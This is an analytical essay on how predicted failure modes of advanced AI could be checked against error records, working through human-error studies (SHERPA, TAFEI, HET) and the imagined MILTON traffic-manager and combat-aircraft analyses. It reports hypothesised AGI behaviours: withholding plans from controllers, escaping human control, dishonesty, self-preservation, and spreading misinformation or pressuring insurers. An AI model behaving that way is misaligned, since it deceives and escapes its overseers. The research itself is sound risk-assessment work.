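# Predicted failure modes of advanced AI systems: the missing error data and what it means for error taxonomies

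## What checking a predicted failure requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can. Definitions differ, and so do views on whether such a system already exists. For more than a decade, researchers have written about how an AGI might fail. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, reviewed sixteen peer-reviewed articles on the subject. The dangers they found included systems that remove themselves from human control, systems with unsafe goals and systems with poor morals.

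Each of these dangers is a prediction, and risk managers in other fields routinely compare their predictions with what later went wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that some risk management standards emphasize this comparison. Nobody has made it for AGI, because no system that researchers agree to call an AGI has an operating record.

### One prediction and what would test it

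McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, imagined an AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state around 2050, and asked what could go wrong if information failed to pass between it and the people and machines around it. One failure they list is that the system withholds its plans from its human controllers, "intentionally or unintentionally". The controllers would then not know what it was about to do and might be unable to keep control of it.

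Suppose a state government installed such a traffic manager, and five years later someone wanted to know whether the prediction had come true.

That person would need to know which system the prediction was about, because a prediction about AGI in general can't be checked against a particular system's logs. Only three of the sixteen articles in the 2021 review described what the AGI does; the rest referred to a generic AGI. McLean and colleagues regard this as a significant limitation, since most formal methods of risk assessment need at least a description of the system's tasks and goals.

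The task also needs to be defined. A traffic manager might revise its signal timings every few seconds, and control room staff would not want to read every revision. Someone has to specify what counts as a plan, who should receive it and how far ahead, because without such a rule, not reporting a plan is not an error.

An analyst checks the predictions against criterion data, a record of the errors that occurred, compiled independently of the list of predictions. If the reporting form has a box for "plan withheld" and none for "plan sent in a form nobody could read", the first error will look more common than it is and the second will go unrecorded. Withheld plans are also hard to identify, because an unsent message leaves nothing in the controllers' files, which look the same whether the system had no plan or kept one back. Only a trace, a step-by-step log of what the system read, wrote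 and did, could separate the two cases, and it would have to come from a source other than the system's own account.

A count of errors also needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which the error could have happened. Twelve withheld plans in a year is a rate of 3% if the system had 400 plans to report, and three in a million if it had four million. The denominator also matters when the count is zero. A system that withholds one plan in four would report ten plans in a row about 6% of the time, so a clean record over ten plans gives the controllers little evidence that withholding is rare.

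Finally, the people who read the record have to classify events in the same way. If one reader labels an event "plan withheld", another labels it "plan sent late", and they cannot agree, neither can say whether the prediction was right.

### The terms

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can fail to do what it should. The term is standard in engineering, where Failure Mode and Effects Analysis breaks a system into its elements and examines how each might fail, why, and with what effect. An error mode is the narrower term for the observable form of a single wrong step, such as an action omitted or an action done on the wrong object. In the traffic example, the failure mode is that controllers lose oversight of the system's plans. Several error modes could cause this, since the system might omit the message, send it too late, send it to the wrong desk or leave out the important part.

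The distinction matters in practice because a log can show an omission without directly showing whether it was deliberate, and the prediction covers both possibilities. A faulty data link and a system that conceals its plans would both be recorded as "message omitted", but they would need almost entirely different remedies.

An error taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting errors. It can sort them by observable form, supposed cause or consequence, and two taxonomies that use different criteria will divide the same error log differently.

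Validity here means how well predicted errors match the errors that occur. An analyst can miss errors that happen or predict errors that do not. If a study counted only the misses, an analyst could score well by predicting every imaginable error, so validation studies have used measures such as the sensitivity index, which combines the share of real errors predicted and the share of non-errors correctly left out into a score from 0 to 1.

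Reliability is the extent to which different analysts, or the same analyst on two occasions, give the same answer. It does not guarantee validity, because two analysts who share a wrong idea of how the traffic manager works may produce identical lists of errors that never happen. But a good validity score is hard to interpret without reliability, because it may reflect one analyst's skill rather than the method.

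### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure agreement between two raters is to count how often they agree. The trouble is that two people who sorted log entries by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 entries from the traffic manager's log and decide for each one whether the system withheld a plan.

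| | Rater B: withheld | Rater B: not withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: withheld | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Rater A: not withheld | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 entries, so observed agreement is 0.85. Rater A chooses "withheld" 20% of the time and rater B 25% of the time. If their choices were independent, they would both choose "withheld" in 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of cases and both choose "not withheld" in 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which makes chance agreement 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

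The correction for chance matters most when errors are rare, as one hopes they would be on a road network. Suppose each rater finds only five withheld plans in 100 entries, with just one entry in common. They still agree on 92 entries, more than before, but chance agreement has risen to 0.905, so kappa drops to about 0.16. Nearly all of their agreement is on entries that neither flagged, and they agree on only one of the nine that at least one of them flagged. Reporting only "92% agreement" would hide this.

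Kappa also requires raters to work separately. In the traffic study, one author sorted the predicted risks into categories, a second reviewed the sorting, and they resolved their disagreements through discussion. This is a reasonable way to produce a clean list, but it doesn't measure how much two people working separately would have disagreed. McLean and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the research team validated their models or the predicted risks.

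### Why "no AGI error data" depends on the definition of AGI

Whether error data for AGI exist depends on how one defines AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares definitions and finds that they differ on basic choices. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does most work of economic value better than people can, so the standard is an economic one. Other definitions require physical competence. The test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Definitions also differ on whether a system must think like a human or only produce human-like results.

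These choices can reverse the answer for a single system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It applies six families of definition to evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other families, including those based on human psychological testing and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that the systems replace labour, and the sixth family rejects yes-or-no verdicts. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and Aguilera Briones notes that the analysis still needs testing with other raters, so the reliability of sorting definitions is unmeasured, as it is for sorting failures.

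Even a shared set of test results does not settle how close a system is to AGI, because the score depends on how the results are combined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a scale from 0 to 100%, with AGI at 100%, based on the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. OpenAI's GPT-5 model scored 58% on a simple average across abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combined the same results so that strength in one ability could not make up for the near-absence of another, which gave a score of 24%.

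The dispute turned to a specific model in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). The company did not formally claim this in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such an announcement muddies the debate (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026). Marcus judged that Astra met one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage (Diario TI, *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de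 la AGI*, 2026).

If Brockman and Huang are right, the error record of AGI has begun and the logs of Astra's work belong in it, but if Marcus is right, those logs come from a very capable system that is not an AGI. Either way, error records exist for frontier agents, the most capable current AI systems when they carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and the agent incidents of 2026 have added to them. No such record exists for a system that all sides accept as an AGI.

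An open definition of AGI also lets forecasters decide after the fact whether a system counts. If a predicted failure never appears in Astra's logs, the forecaster can reply that Astra was not the kind of system they had in mind, and if it does appear, they can claim Astra as an AGI. Analysts can prevent this by fixing the description of the system before they look at the record. If a prediction concerns a system that makes its own plans, directs vehicles and reports to a control room, they can test it on any system that does all three, whatever its makers call it. Aguilera Briones likewise holds that research on how systems behave and what risks they pose does not need to settle the definition first.

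### Three gaps in the record

People who say that there are no data on AGI errors may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

Sometimes there is no system to observe. McLean and colleagues knew of no AGI for road management under development, so they knew of no outside experts who could have reviewed their model. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) had the same problem when they analysed an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. Among the risks of present-day AI, Ziosi and colleagues single out loss of control as hard to measure because relevant historical data is lacking.

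In other cases the system exists and somebody has observed it, but the records stay with the company. Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published high-level, anonymised statistics on how people use their models. But disclosure is limited overall, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the logging and reporting of how applications behave in use as inconsistent and rarely standardised. Outside assessors do not necessarily supply the missing information. In early audits the developer often chose and paid the assessor and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Assessors who see only a model's outputs also tend to detect fewer of its risks than those with deeper access. In the traffic manager example, the operator would have five years of traces but would have published only a press release.

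The remaining gap concerns records that are public but not comparable. The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, both collect reports of harm from AI, but participation is voluntary and the two do not interoperate. The reported cases may be those that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious. Incident collections also leave out uneventful runs, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. Controlled tests include those runs, but small differences in prompting and set-up can change their results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's model that also preserves the model's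 internal state between moves. Pooling the failures from both runs into one error rate would average two different systems, even though both used the same model.

A legislature could order developers to release their logs, and a standards body could prescribe common categories and denominators, but neither could supply error records for a system that hasn't been built.

Researchers have therefore used substitutes for the missing error data. One is evidence from human operators, for whom investigators did compare predicted errors with observed ones. The others are analyses of imagined AGI systems, theory, experiments on present models, logs of AI agents, incident reports, and statistical extrapolation to future systems.

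## Human error predictions compared with observed errors

In the 1940s the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why pilots often retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps after landing. He found that identical toggle switches, side by side, controlled the gear and the flaps, and concluded that this "pilot error" was really the designer's error. From this case, Stanton and Baber conclude in *Error by design* that if a device's design makes particular mistakes likely, an analyst who knows the device and the task should be able to predict them.

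Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have developed many methods for predicting human error, but they have checked only a few of them against errors that people made. They have checked the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) several times. D. E. Embrey presented SHERPA in 1986, and it came out of the nuclear and petrochemical industries.

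### How an analyst uses SHERPA

The analyst starts with a hierarchical task analysis, which divides a goal into smaller goals and those into single operations, with a plan for the order in which a person does them. For example, the analyst divides landing an airliner into setting up the approach, lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft to land, then divides each of these further, down to steps as small as turning one knob.

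The analyst then assigns each of these smallest steps to one of five types of behaviour. Each type has its own list of error modes, with 24 modes across the five lists.

| Type of behaviour | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing a button | Too long or too short; mistimed; in the wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right operation on the wrong object; wrong operation on the right object; omitted; incomplete; wrong operation on the wrong object |
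| Retrieval | Reading a value from a screen | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
| Checking | Making a procedural check | Omitted; incomplete; right check on the wrong object; wrong check on the right object; mistimed; wrong check on the wrong object |
| Selection | Choosing one alternative over another | Omitted; wrong selection |
| Information communication | Talking to another party | Information not communicated; wrong information communicated; communication incomplete |

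The psychologists' distinction between slips, lapses and mistakes, which turns on what the person intended, plays no part in these modes.

For each mode on the list, the analyst decides whether the error is credible, meaning that someone could make it at this step. This is a matter of judgement, so a cautious analyst may list eight errors where a bolder one lists two. The analyst fills in a table with one row for each credible error, recording its consequence, a step at which the operator could still correct it (or "none"), its probability and criticality (each rated low, medium or high), and a proposed remedy. Low probability means that the error hardly ever occurs, medium that it has occurred once or twice, and high that it occurs frequently.

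*Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck* (Harris, Stanton and colleagues) gives two such rows for a single cockpit step. The pilot has to slow the aircraft by turning the speed knob on the Flight Control Unit, the panel pilots use to set the autopilot's targets. Turning a knob is an action, and the rows cover two of the ten action modes.

| | Wrong direction | Right operation, wrong object |
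|---|---|---|
| Error | The pilot turns the speed knob the wrong way | The pilot dials the speed into another knob, such as the one for heading |
| Consequence | The aircraft speeds up instead of slowing down | The autopilot treats the speed value as a course, and the aircraft leaves its descent path |
| Recovery | At the neighbouring step | Immediate |
| Probability | Medium | Medium |
| Criticality | Medium | High |
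| Remedy | Clearer labels; a sound that signals increase or decrease | Better labels; more separation between the knobs |

### Eight analysts and 46 pilots

In 1996 a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that the agency evaluate new flight decks for errors that their design makes more likely. Harris and colleagues wanted to know whether SHERPA was good enough for these evaluations, and whether people with no background in human factors could use it. They did not estimate error probabilities, because FAA guidance suggested that nobody could do so reliably for crew errors, and because an analyst who overlooks some errors will underestimate the total probability anyway.

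Eight engineering graduates aged between 22 and 55 learned the method on non-aviation tasks. They then received a task analysis that divided a normal automatic landing at New Orleans into about 22 subtasks, the list of error modes, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on Microsoft's flight simulator. They predicted the errors that pilots might make, and repeated the exercise four weeks later.

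It was harder to find out which errors pilots actually make. Accidents are rare, and accident reports are not detailed enough to show which small errors contributed. Incident reports are far more common, but Harris and colleagues found that they contained even less detail about how pilots had used their equipment. So although aviation runs confidential reporting schemes, it still had no criterion data for errors as small as a wrongly turned knob.

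The researchers therefore sent a questionnaire to pilots at three British airlines who flew the aircraft, which they call Aircraft X. The questionnaire's 70 items covered the controls one by one. For each error, pilots answered yes or no to whether they had ever made it and whether they knew of a colleague who had. They could also add errors missing from the list. Forty-six pilots replied in time. They had flown an average of 6,832 hours, including 1,185 on this type of aircraft.

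The 46 pilots reported 57 types of error. Thirty-six had adjusted the heading knob instead of the speed knob, and 18 had turned the speed knob the wrong way, so both rows of the worked example describe errors that pilots have made. Nine had left the landing gear up until someone reminded them.

The eight analysts' pooled lists contained 56 errors. Harris and colleagues compared these with the pilots' 57 errors using four counts from signal detection theory, a framework for judging how well an observer tells signals from noise.

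| | Pilots reported the error | No pilot reported the error |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts predicted it | 52 hits | 4 false alarms |
| Analysts did not predict it | 5 misses | 179 correct rejections |

### Working the sensitivity index through

The four counts go into the sensitivity index as follows:

sensitivity index = [hits / (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)] / 2

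For the pooled lists, the hit rate is 52/57, or 0.912, and the false-alarm rate is 4/183, or 0.022. The index is therefore (0.912 + 0.978) / 2, or about 0.95. Harris and colleagues report it as roughly 0.9 and call it exceptionally high.

The useful part of the scale starts at 0.5, because an analyst would score 0.5 by predicting all 240 candidate errors, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, or by predicting none. Harris and colleagues write that single analysts had a validity of about 0.6, towards the lower end of what they consider acceptable, but their table of results shows means of 0.68 for the first session and 0.71 for the second. On any of these figures, a single trained novice did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

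Equal scores can also come from very different lists. Three of the eight analysts scored 0.76 in the second session, among them these two:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 4 | 98 | 116 | 6 | 153 |
| Analyst 8 | 71 | 42 | 33 | 227 |

Analyst 4 missed almost none of the errors, but more than half of this analyst's predictions were wrong. Most of Analyst 8's predictions were right, but this analyst missed about a third of the errors. Harris and colleagues argue that a safety-critical industry should accept more false alarms in order to catch more errors. Stanton and Baber worry that analysts who raise too many false alarms will ruin the method's credibility. Which of them is right depends on how much work it takes to follow up a false alarm. The index doesn't help decide between them because it weights the two rates equally, however much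 work that is.

The index rises from about 0.7 for individual analysts to over 0.9 for the pool, but the two tables must be based on counts of different things. The pooled table has 57 observed errors, while nearly all the individual scores are based on 104. The pooled table also has only four false alarms, while analyst 4 alone had 116. If an error counts as predicted when any of the eight analysts predicted it, pooling can add false alarms but never remove them. Perhaps one table covers broad types of error and the other covers errors at particular task steps. Harris and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the gain in the index can't be taken as the benefit of using several analysts.

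Their reliability figure also needs careful reading. They report a correlation of about 0.7 between the two sessions and call it moderate, but they don't say what they correlated. It is very unlikely to have been the sensitivity scores, since the eight pairs of scores in their table correlate at only about 0.3. Perhaps they correlated the predictions themselves. Either way, the figure doesn't measure agreement between different analysts, for which a statistic like Cohen's kappa would be more suitable.

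### How good was the pilots' record?

Harris and colleagues compiled the questionnaire partly from the same task analysis that they gave to the analysts, so the predictions and the record were not fully independent. For example, two pilots might each assume that the other has set the altitude. If the task analysis has no step for agreeing who does what, an analyst working through the steps is unlikely to predict that error, and a questionnaire based on those steps is unlikely to ask about it. The error would then count as neither a hit nor a miss.

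The researchers took steps against this. They watched crews on a series of flights, interviewed qualified pilots, added errors from both sources to the questionnaire and left space for more. The 57 reported error types include some that pilots wrote in. But the researchers report no separate score for errors that came from outside the task analysis, which would have been a stricter test of SHERPA.

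A "false alarm" in this study is a predicted error that no pilot in the survey had yet reported. If one pilot in a hundred has made or heard of a given error, there is a 63% chance that none of 46 pilots will mention it. The four false alarms have little effect on the index, which would rise only from 0.95 to 0.96 if all four turned out to be real errors. The 179 correct rejections matter more, since the study counts each one as correct only because no pilot reported the error. If 20 of those errors had happened, the hit rate would fall to 52 out of 77 and the index to 0.83.

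None of the 46 pilots admitted to moving the flap lever when they meant to move the speed brake, but three knew of someone who had. Second-hand reports capture errors that people are reluctant to admit, though the three pilots may have heard the same story. Such duplication doesn't matter for a list of errors that have ever happened, because one true report is enough to include an error.

The survey can't provide an error rate because it established that 36 pilots had used the wrong knob at least once, but not how many approaches they had flown. SHERPA's probability ratings therefore remain untested. In the worked example, both errors are rated "medium", although twice as many pilots had used the wrong knob as had turned the right knob the wrong way. This is only a hint that the ratings are coarse.

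### An error list made for the flight deck

Much the same group of researchers then built the Human Error Template (HET), a method for cockpits alone. It drops SHERPA's five types of behaviour and has the analyst go through a single list of twelve error modes at every step. *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)* (Stanton, Harris and colleagues, 2006) compared HET with SHERPA, the Human Error In Systems Tool (HEIST) and an adaptation of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to human error. The task was again an approach and landing in a modern, highly automated airliner, and the predictions were again judged against errors reported for it. HET outperformed the other three methods.

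Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting pilot error*, also tested whether it helps to pool predictions across methods as well as analysts. The pooled predictions had higher sensitivity than SHERPA, HAZOP or HEIST, but not higher than HET alone. Stanton and colleagues still recommend using several methods and several analysts. Their result best supports that advice where no purpose-built method exists. Where one does, a short list fitted to the work seems able to do as well as a large pool of predictions from general lists.

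The test favoured HET, because its developers designed it for flight decks and tested it on a flight deck task. Its scores are therefore little evidence of how well the twelve modes would work in a control room or a hospital. SHERPA, borrowed from the process industries, worked tolerably in a cockpit, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to carry an error taxonomy from one kind of operator to another. But a list written for the cockpit worked better, which is a reason for caution.

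### Ticket machines and chocolate bars

The flight deck studies built on earlier studies of simpler equipment, in which researchers observed errors directly instead of asking about them. Baber and Stanton (1996), in *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, predicted the errors that passengers would make with a ticket machine and compared them with errors in actual use. They used SHERPA, under the name Predictive Human Error Analysis, and their own method, Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI). The predictions compared favourably with the observations and took far less time to produce.

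TAFEI models the device as well as the user's actions. The analyst lists the device's possible states, marks which human action moves it from one state to another, and draws up a matrix of every possible transition. Baber and Stanton's *Task Analysis for Error Identification* uses a wristwatch as an example. Pulling the crown out by one stop lets the wearer change the date, and pulling it out by two lets them change the time. For someone who wants to change the time, the two-stop transition is "legal" and the one-stop transition is "illegal", meaning that it is possible but does not lead to the goal. Every illegal transition is a predicted error. The list of errors stays short because the analyst considers only transitions that the device allows, whereas a SHERPA analyst can attach up to ten error modes to a single action.

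Observers recorded more than 300 transactions at the ticket machines in London Underground stations. It is hard to establish how accurate the predictions were, because Baber and Stanton have described the result in three ways. In the account that uses the wristwatch, passengers made 15 types of error, of which SHERPA had predicted 12 and TAFEI 10. In *Error by design*, the 15 are types "associated with ticket purchase", and only nine of SHERPA's 12 occurred, so three of its predictions are hits in one account and false alarms in the other. In *Rewritable Routines in Human Interaction with Public Technology*, they write that TAFEI predicted 80% of the observed errors, although ten out of 15 would be 67%. In all three accounts the methods predicted most of the passengers' errors, but a more exact claim would be unsafe. The analysts were two experts, the developers of TAFEI. Their predictions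 correlated at about 0.9, as one might expect of two people who had worked on the method together for years.

The observations are better than the scores. The observers saw 90% of the error types within the first 20 transactions and no new type after 75. This is evidence that they recorded nearly all the common errors, and the pilot survey has no comparable evidence. They could still have missed rare errors, since an error that occurs once in a thousand transactions has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300.

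To test whether people other than the developers could use the methods, the researchers asked students to predict what could go wrong when someone buys a Lion Bar for 24p from a confectionery machine with a 50p coin. Observers watched 75 purchases without the customers' knowledge and recorded nine types of error. Each group had 36 students. One group heard a lecture and saw a video on human error, then used its own judgement, which the researchers call the heuristic method. The other students had an additional hour of training in SHERPA or TAFEI.

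Baber and Stanton put the accuracy of the SHERPA group at 68%, the TAFEI group at 48% and the heuristic group at 27%. The structured methods helped, but part of their advantage may have come from the materials, because the students who used SHERPA or TAFEI received a finished task analysis of the purchase and the heuristic group did not.

The sensitivity index ranks the two methods differently. *Validating TAFEI* gives scores of 0.73 to 0.76 for novices using SHERPA in an earlier trial on the same kind of machine, and 0.73 for Stanton and Baber's own students on their first attempt with TAFEI.

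| Method, novice analysts | Share of observed errors predicted | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | 68% | about 20% | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| TAFEI, first attempt | 48% | about 2% | 0.73 |

A method with which students missed more than half of the errors therefore scored about the same as one with which they found two thirds. TAFEI's score depends heavily on how the researchers counted correct rejections. They took the number of cells in the transition matrix as the number of possible errors, which left about 69 non-errors, and the students predicted almost none of them. A larger matrix with more far-fetched transitions would have raised the score even if the students had predicted no better. Sensitivity scores, including the flight deck scores, are therefore not comparable between studies that used different lists of candidate errors.

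The TAFEI students repeated the exercise twice at weekly intervals, and their mean score rose to 0.78 and then 0.79. Stanton and Baber attribute this to practice, but between sessions the students had access to the observational data, which contained the right answers, so the later scores do not measure prediction. Even with the answers available, the students missed an average of 3.6 of the nine errors in the last session. Only one of the 36 students initially predicted that customers would push the flap too early, which some did, but 14 predicted it by the third session. The number who predicted that a customer would put in coins and walk away also rose, from 11 to 19, although no customer in the sample had done so.

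Reliability was the weak point of both methods. Stanton and Baber cite between-session correlations of 0.32 to 0.65 for SHERPA, and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.67 for TAFEI. The TAFEI figures are based on students' sensitivity scores, so they show whether the students who did well in one session also did well in another, but not whether a student predicted the same errors twice. Stanton and Baber suggest that inexperience may explain the moderate correlations, and point to the much higher agreement between the two experts.

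Despite these defects, the studies compare predictions with the errors customers were seen making at a machine, a criterion that doesn't depend on the analyst. Such a criterion is uncommon in their field. Stanton and Baber criticise the often repeated claim that five to eight assessors can find 80% of a product's usability problems. In much of that literature, the 80% is a share of the problems found with the same technique, or by an expert using it. Few researchers have since tested predictions against observed errors. Stanton (2016), in *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, returned to the question and found very little change in what books on such methods report about reliability and validity.

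### What made these comparisons possible

The analysts predicted errors in a routine automatic landing with a fixed sequence of steps, and the pilots who answered the questionnaire had flown that kind of landing on the same type of aircraft. If the manufacturer had rearranged the Flight Control Unit in the meantime, the predictions and the reports would have concerned different panels. According to Stanton and Baber, the successful applications of TAFEI share further restrictions. The tasks go step by step instead of running continuously or in parallel, the boundary between person and device is clear, and there is mostly one user and one device. They also doubt that a novice could analyse a complex system successfully. An AI traffic manager that revises thousands of signal timings while negotiating with vehicles and a control room would fall well outside the conditions under which anyone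 has tested these methods.

There were also many similar operators. The pilots had similar training and used the same controls, so one pilot's error was evidence of what others might do. Together, 46 pilots had far more opportunities for error than any one pilot could have had. The same applies to the customers at the chocolate machine, but a state that installed a single traffic manager would have only one operator to learn from.

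Most of the errors were small. Dozens of pilots could report having set the wrong heading because pilots notice that error and correct it. Harris and colleagues think such errors may contribute to accidents, but they found it too difficult to link them to accidents with any certainty. Their comparison supports SHERPA as a way of predicting everyday errors in the use of controls. It offers little evidence about whether the same analysts could have predicted a crash, because only pilots who had survived their errors could answer the survey.

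The people who made the errors could also describe them. A recording of the panel would show that the heading changed, but only the pilot would know that they had meant to reach for the speed knob. Even for the chocolate machine, the researchers identified errors partly by interviewing customers. Such testimony is limited because people forget errors and some prefer not to disclose them. An error that a pilot never noticed could appear in the questionnaire only if a colleague had seen it.

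## Expert analyses of AGI systems that do not yet exist

A SHERPA analysis starts with a task analysis of equipment that people already operate. There is no AGI to observe, so human factors researchers who want to study one have first had to describe an imagined one. They call this description an envisioned world, and it is detailed enough for an analyst to look for the system's risks before anyone builds it.

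McLean and colleagues wrote such a description for MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network), their AGI traffic manager of 2050. In three online workshops, they discussed which parts of today's road management an AGI could take over, then arranged the system's purposes, functions and equipment in a hierarchy. MILTON's goals are to make the roads safer, less congested, less polluting and cheaper to run. It directs autonomous vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems, while some people still drive their own cars. The state government owns MILTON, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

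### Three networks

Six of the eight researchers then met for two days and used a method called Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) to describe MILTON's world as three networks.

| Network | Contents | Links | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 5 tasks with 37 sub-tasks | 15 | Monitoring the road system; managing public relations |
| Social | 33 people, organisations and machines | 546 | MILTON, police, cyclists, phone apps |
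| Information | 41 pieces of information | 433 | Traffic status, crash data, MILTON's plans |

Each link has a direction, so five tasks could have at most 20 links between them, and the researchers drew 15. They linked two tasks if people or machines would do them together or one after the other, or if the result of one would affect the other. They then listed the information that would have to pass along each link. For example, MILTON would have to send "traffic status" to the drivers of semi-autonomous cars so they could choose a route.

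### Following one broken link

In the next step, called Broken Links, the analyst removes one piece of information from one link and writes down what would happen. This step produced the prediction that MILTON might withhold its plans.

The social network includes a link from MILTON to its controllers. The researchers decided that MILTON should send "AGI plans", one of the 41 pieces of information, along this link. The analyst deletes "AGI plans" and asks what the controllers could no longer do. According to the published answer, they could not compare MILTON's plans with the plans it was programmed to follow, so they could not keep an appropriate level of control. McLean and colleagues classified this under the risk that MILTON removes itself from human control.

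The first part of the answer follows directly from the network, since controllers can't compare plans they don't receive. The loss of control is a further judgement, because the controllers might still see the commands that MILTON sends to vehicles and switch it off in time.

Other entries depend even more on the analyst. According to the published table, if MILTON stopped explaining its decisions, the controllers would lose trust in it, and MILTON might begin to be dishonest with them. Nothing in the network connects a missing explanation to dishonesty, so McLean, who broke the links, or one of the colleagues who revised his work must have drawn on other ideas about how an AGI would behave.

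### What the 363 risks count

The researchers found 363 risks, 141 between tasks and 222 between actors. Many belong to more than one category, so the category counts add up to more than 363.

| Category | Between tasks | Between actors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
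| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of the list is fairly mundane. If MILTON doesn't learn the traffic status, for example, it can't relieve congestion.

Each risk is one piece of information missing from one link, so the number of risks depends on how finely the researchers divided the system. For example, they counted "crash/injury data" as one piece of information. Listing crashes and injuries separately would have produced two risks instead of one for every link that carries it. They also kept the tasks broad so that the networks would stay manageable. The network of five tasks has 15 links, while an equally dense network of the 37 sub-tasks would have had about 1,000.

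There are therefore 183 safety risks and 18 economic ones because the researchers expected information that matters for safety to travel along many more links. This doesn't mean that safety failures are ten times as likely, and the total of 363 doesn't measure how dangerous MILTON would be.

McLean and colleagues describe it as a core finding that MILTON would be worse at improving itself or the road system without key information. Their counts of risks to MILTON's own improvement, to the road system's improvement and to both add up to 362 of the 363 risks. Because the finding applies to all but one risk, it gives little information about any of them. It is close to a restatement of the method, because a system that learns from information will learn less whenever an analyst takes some away.

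McLean and colleagues write that their social network includes only links between MILTON and other actors. With 32 other actors, there could be at most 64 such links, but they report 546. The risks they publish from this network all involve links to or from MILTON, so perhaps they used a larger network for their connectivity statistics and a smaller one for the risks. They acknowledge that they missed risks by leaving out links between other actors. For instance, their list would not include the police failing to tell an ambulance crew about a blocked road.

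A more serious restriction is that Broken Links covers only one kind of failure, information that doesn't arrive. Even SHERPA's short list of communication errors includes wrong and incomplete information. No link would be broken if MILTON sent its controllers a false plan, sent the right plan an hour late, or made a terrible decision even though every message arrived.

McLean and colleagues do discuss dangers of this sort. They suggest that MILTON might spread misinformation on social media to get human drivers off the road, or pressure insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. It might even recommend abolishing the road system because of road deaths. But they reached these ideas by thinking about the network's shape and earlier writing on AGI, and an analyst who only broke links would not have found them.

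The team members answer the objection that nobody outside the team had validated the work by saying that they include the developers of both EAST and Broken Links and have long experience of road safety research. That is a reason to believe they applied the method properly, but it doesn't show that the method predicts failures. They could test the method without waiting for an AGI by drawing the networks for an existing traffic control centre, breaking the links, and comparing the resulting list with the centre's fault log, much as Harris and colleagues compared SHERPA's predictions with pilots' reports. Poor agreement would be a reason to doubt the predictions about MILTON, although good agreement would not validate them.

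### The combat aircraft

In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, the same eight researchers (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) used a method called Broken Nodes to analyse an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. The method starts from a hierarchy like the one they drew for MILTON, with the system's purposes at the top and its physical equipment at the bottom. The analyst supposes that one element of the hierarchy fails and asks what would follow. Because the elements include the values the system is supposed to respect, the analyst can consider failures other than missing messages.

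The experts concluded that the most critical risks would come from the AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

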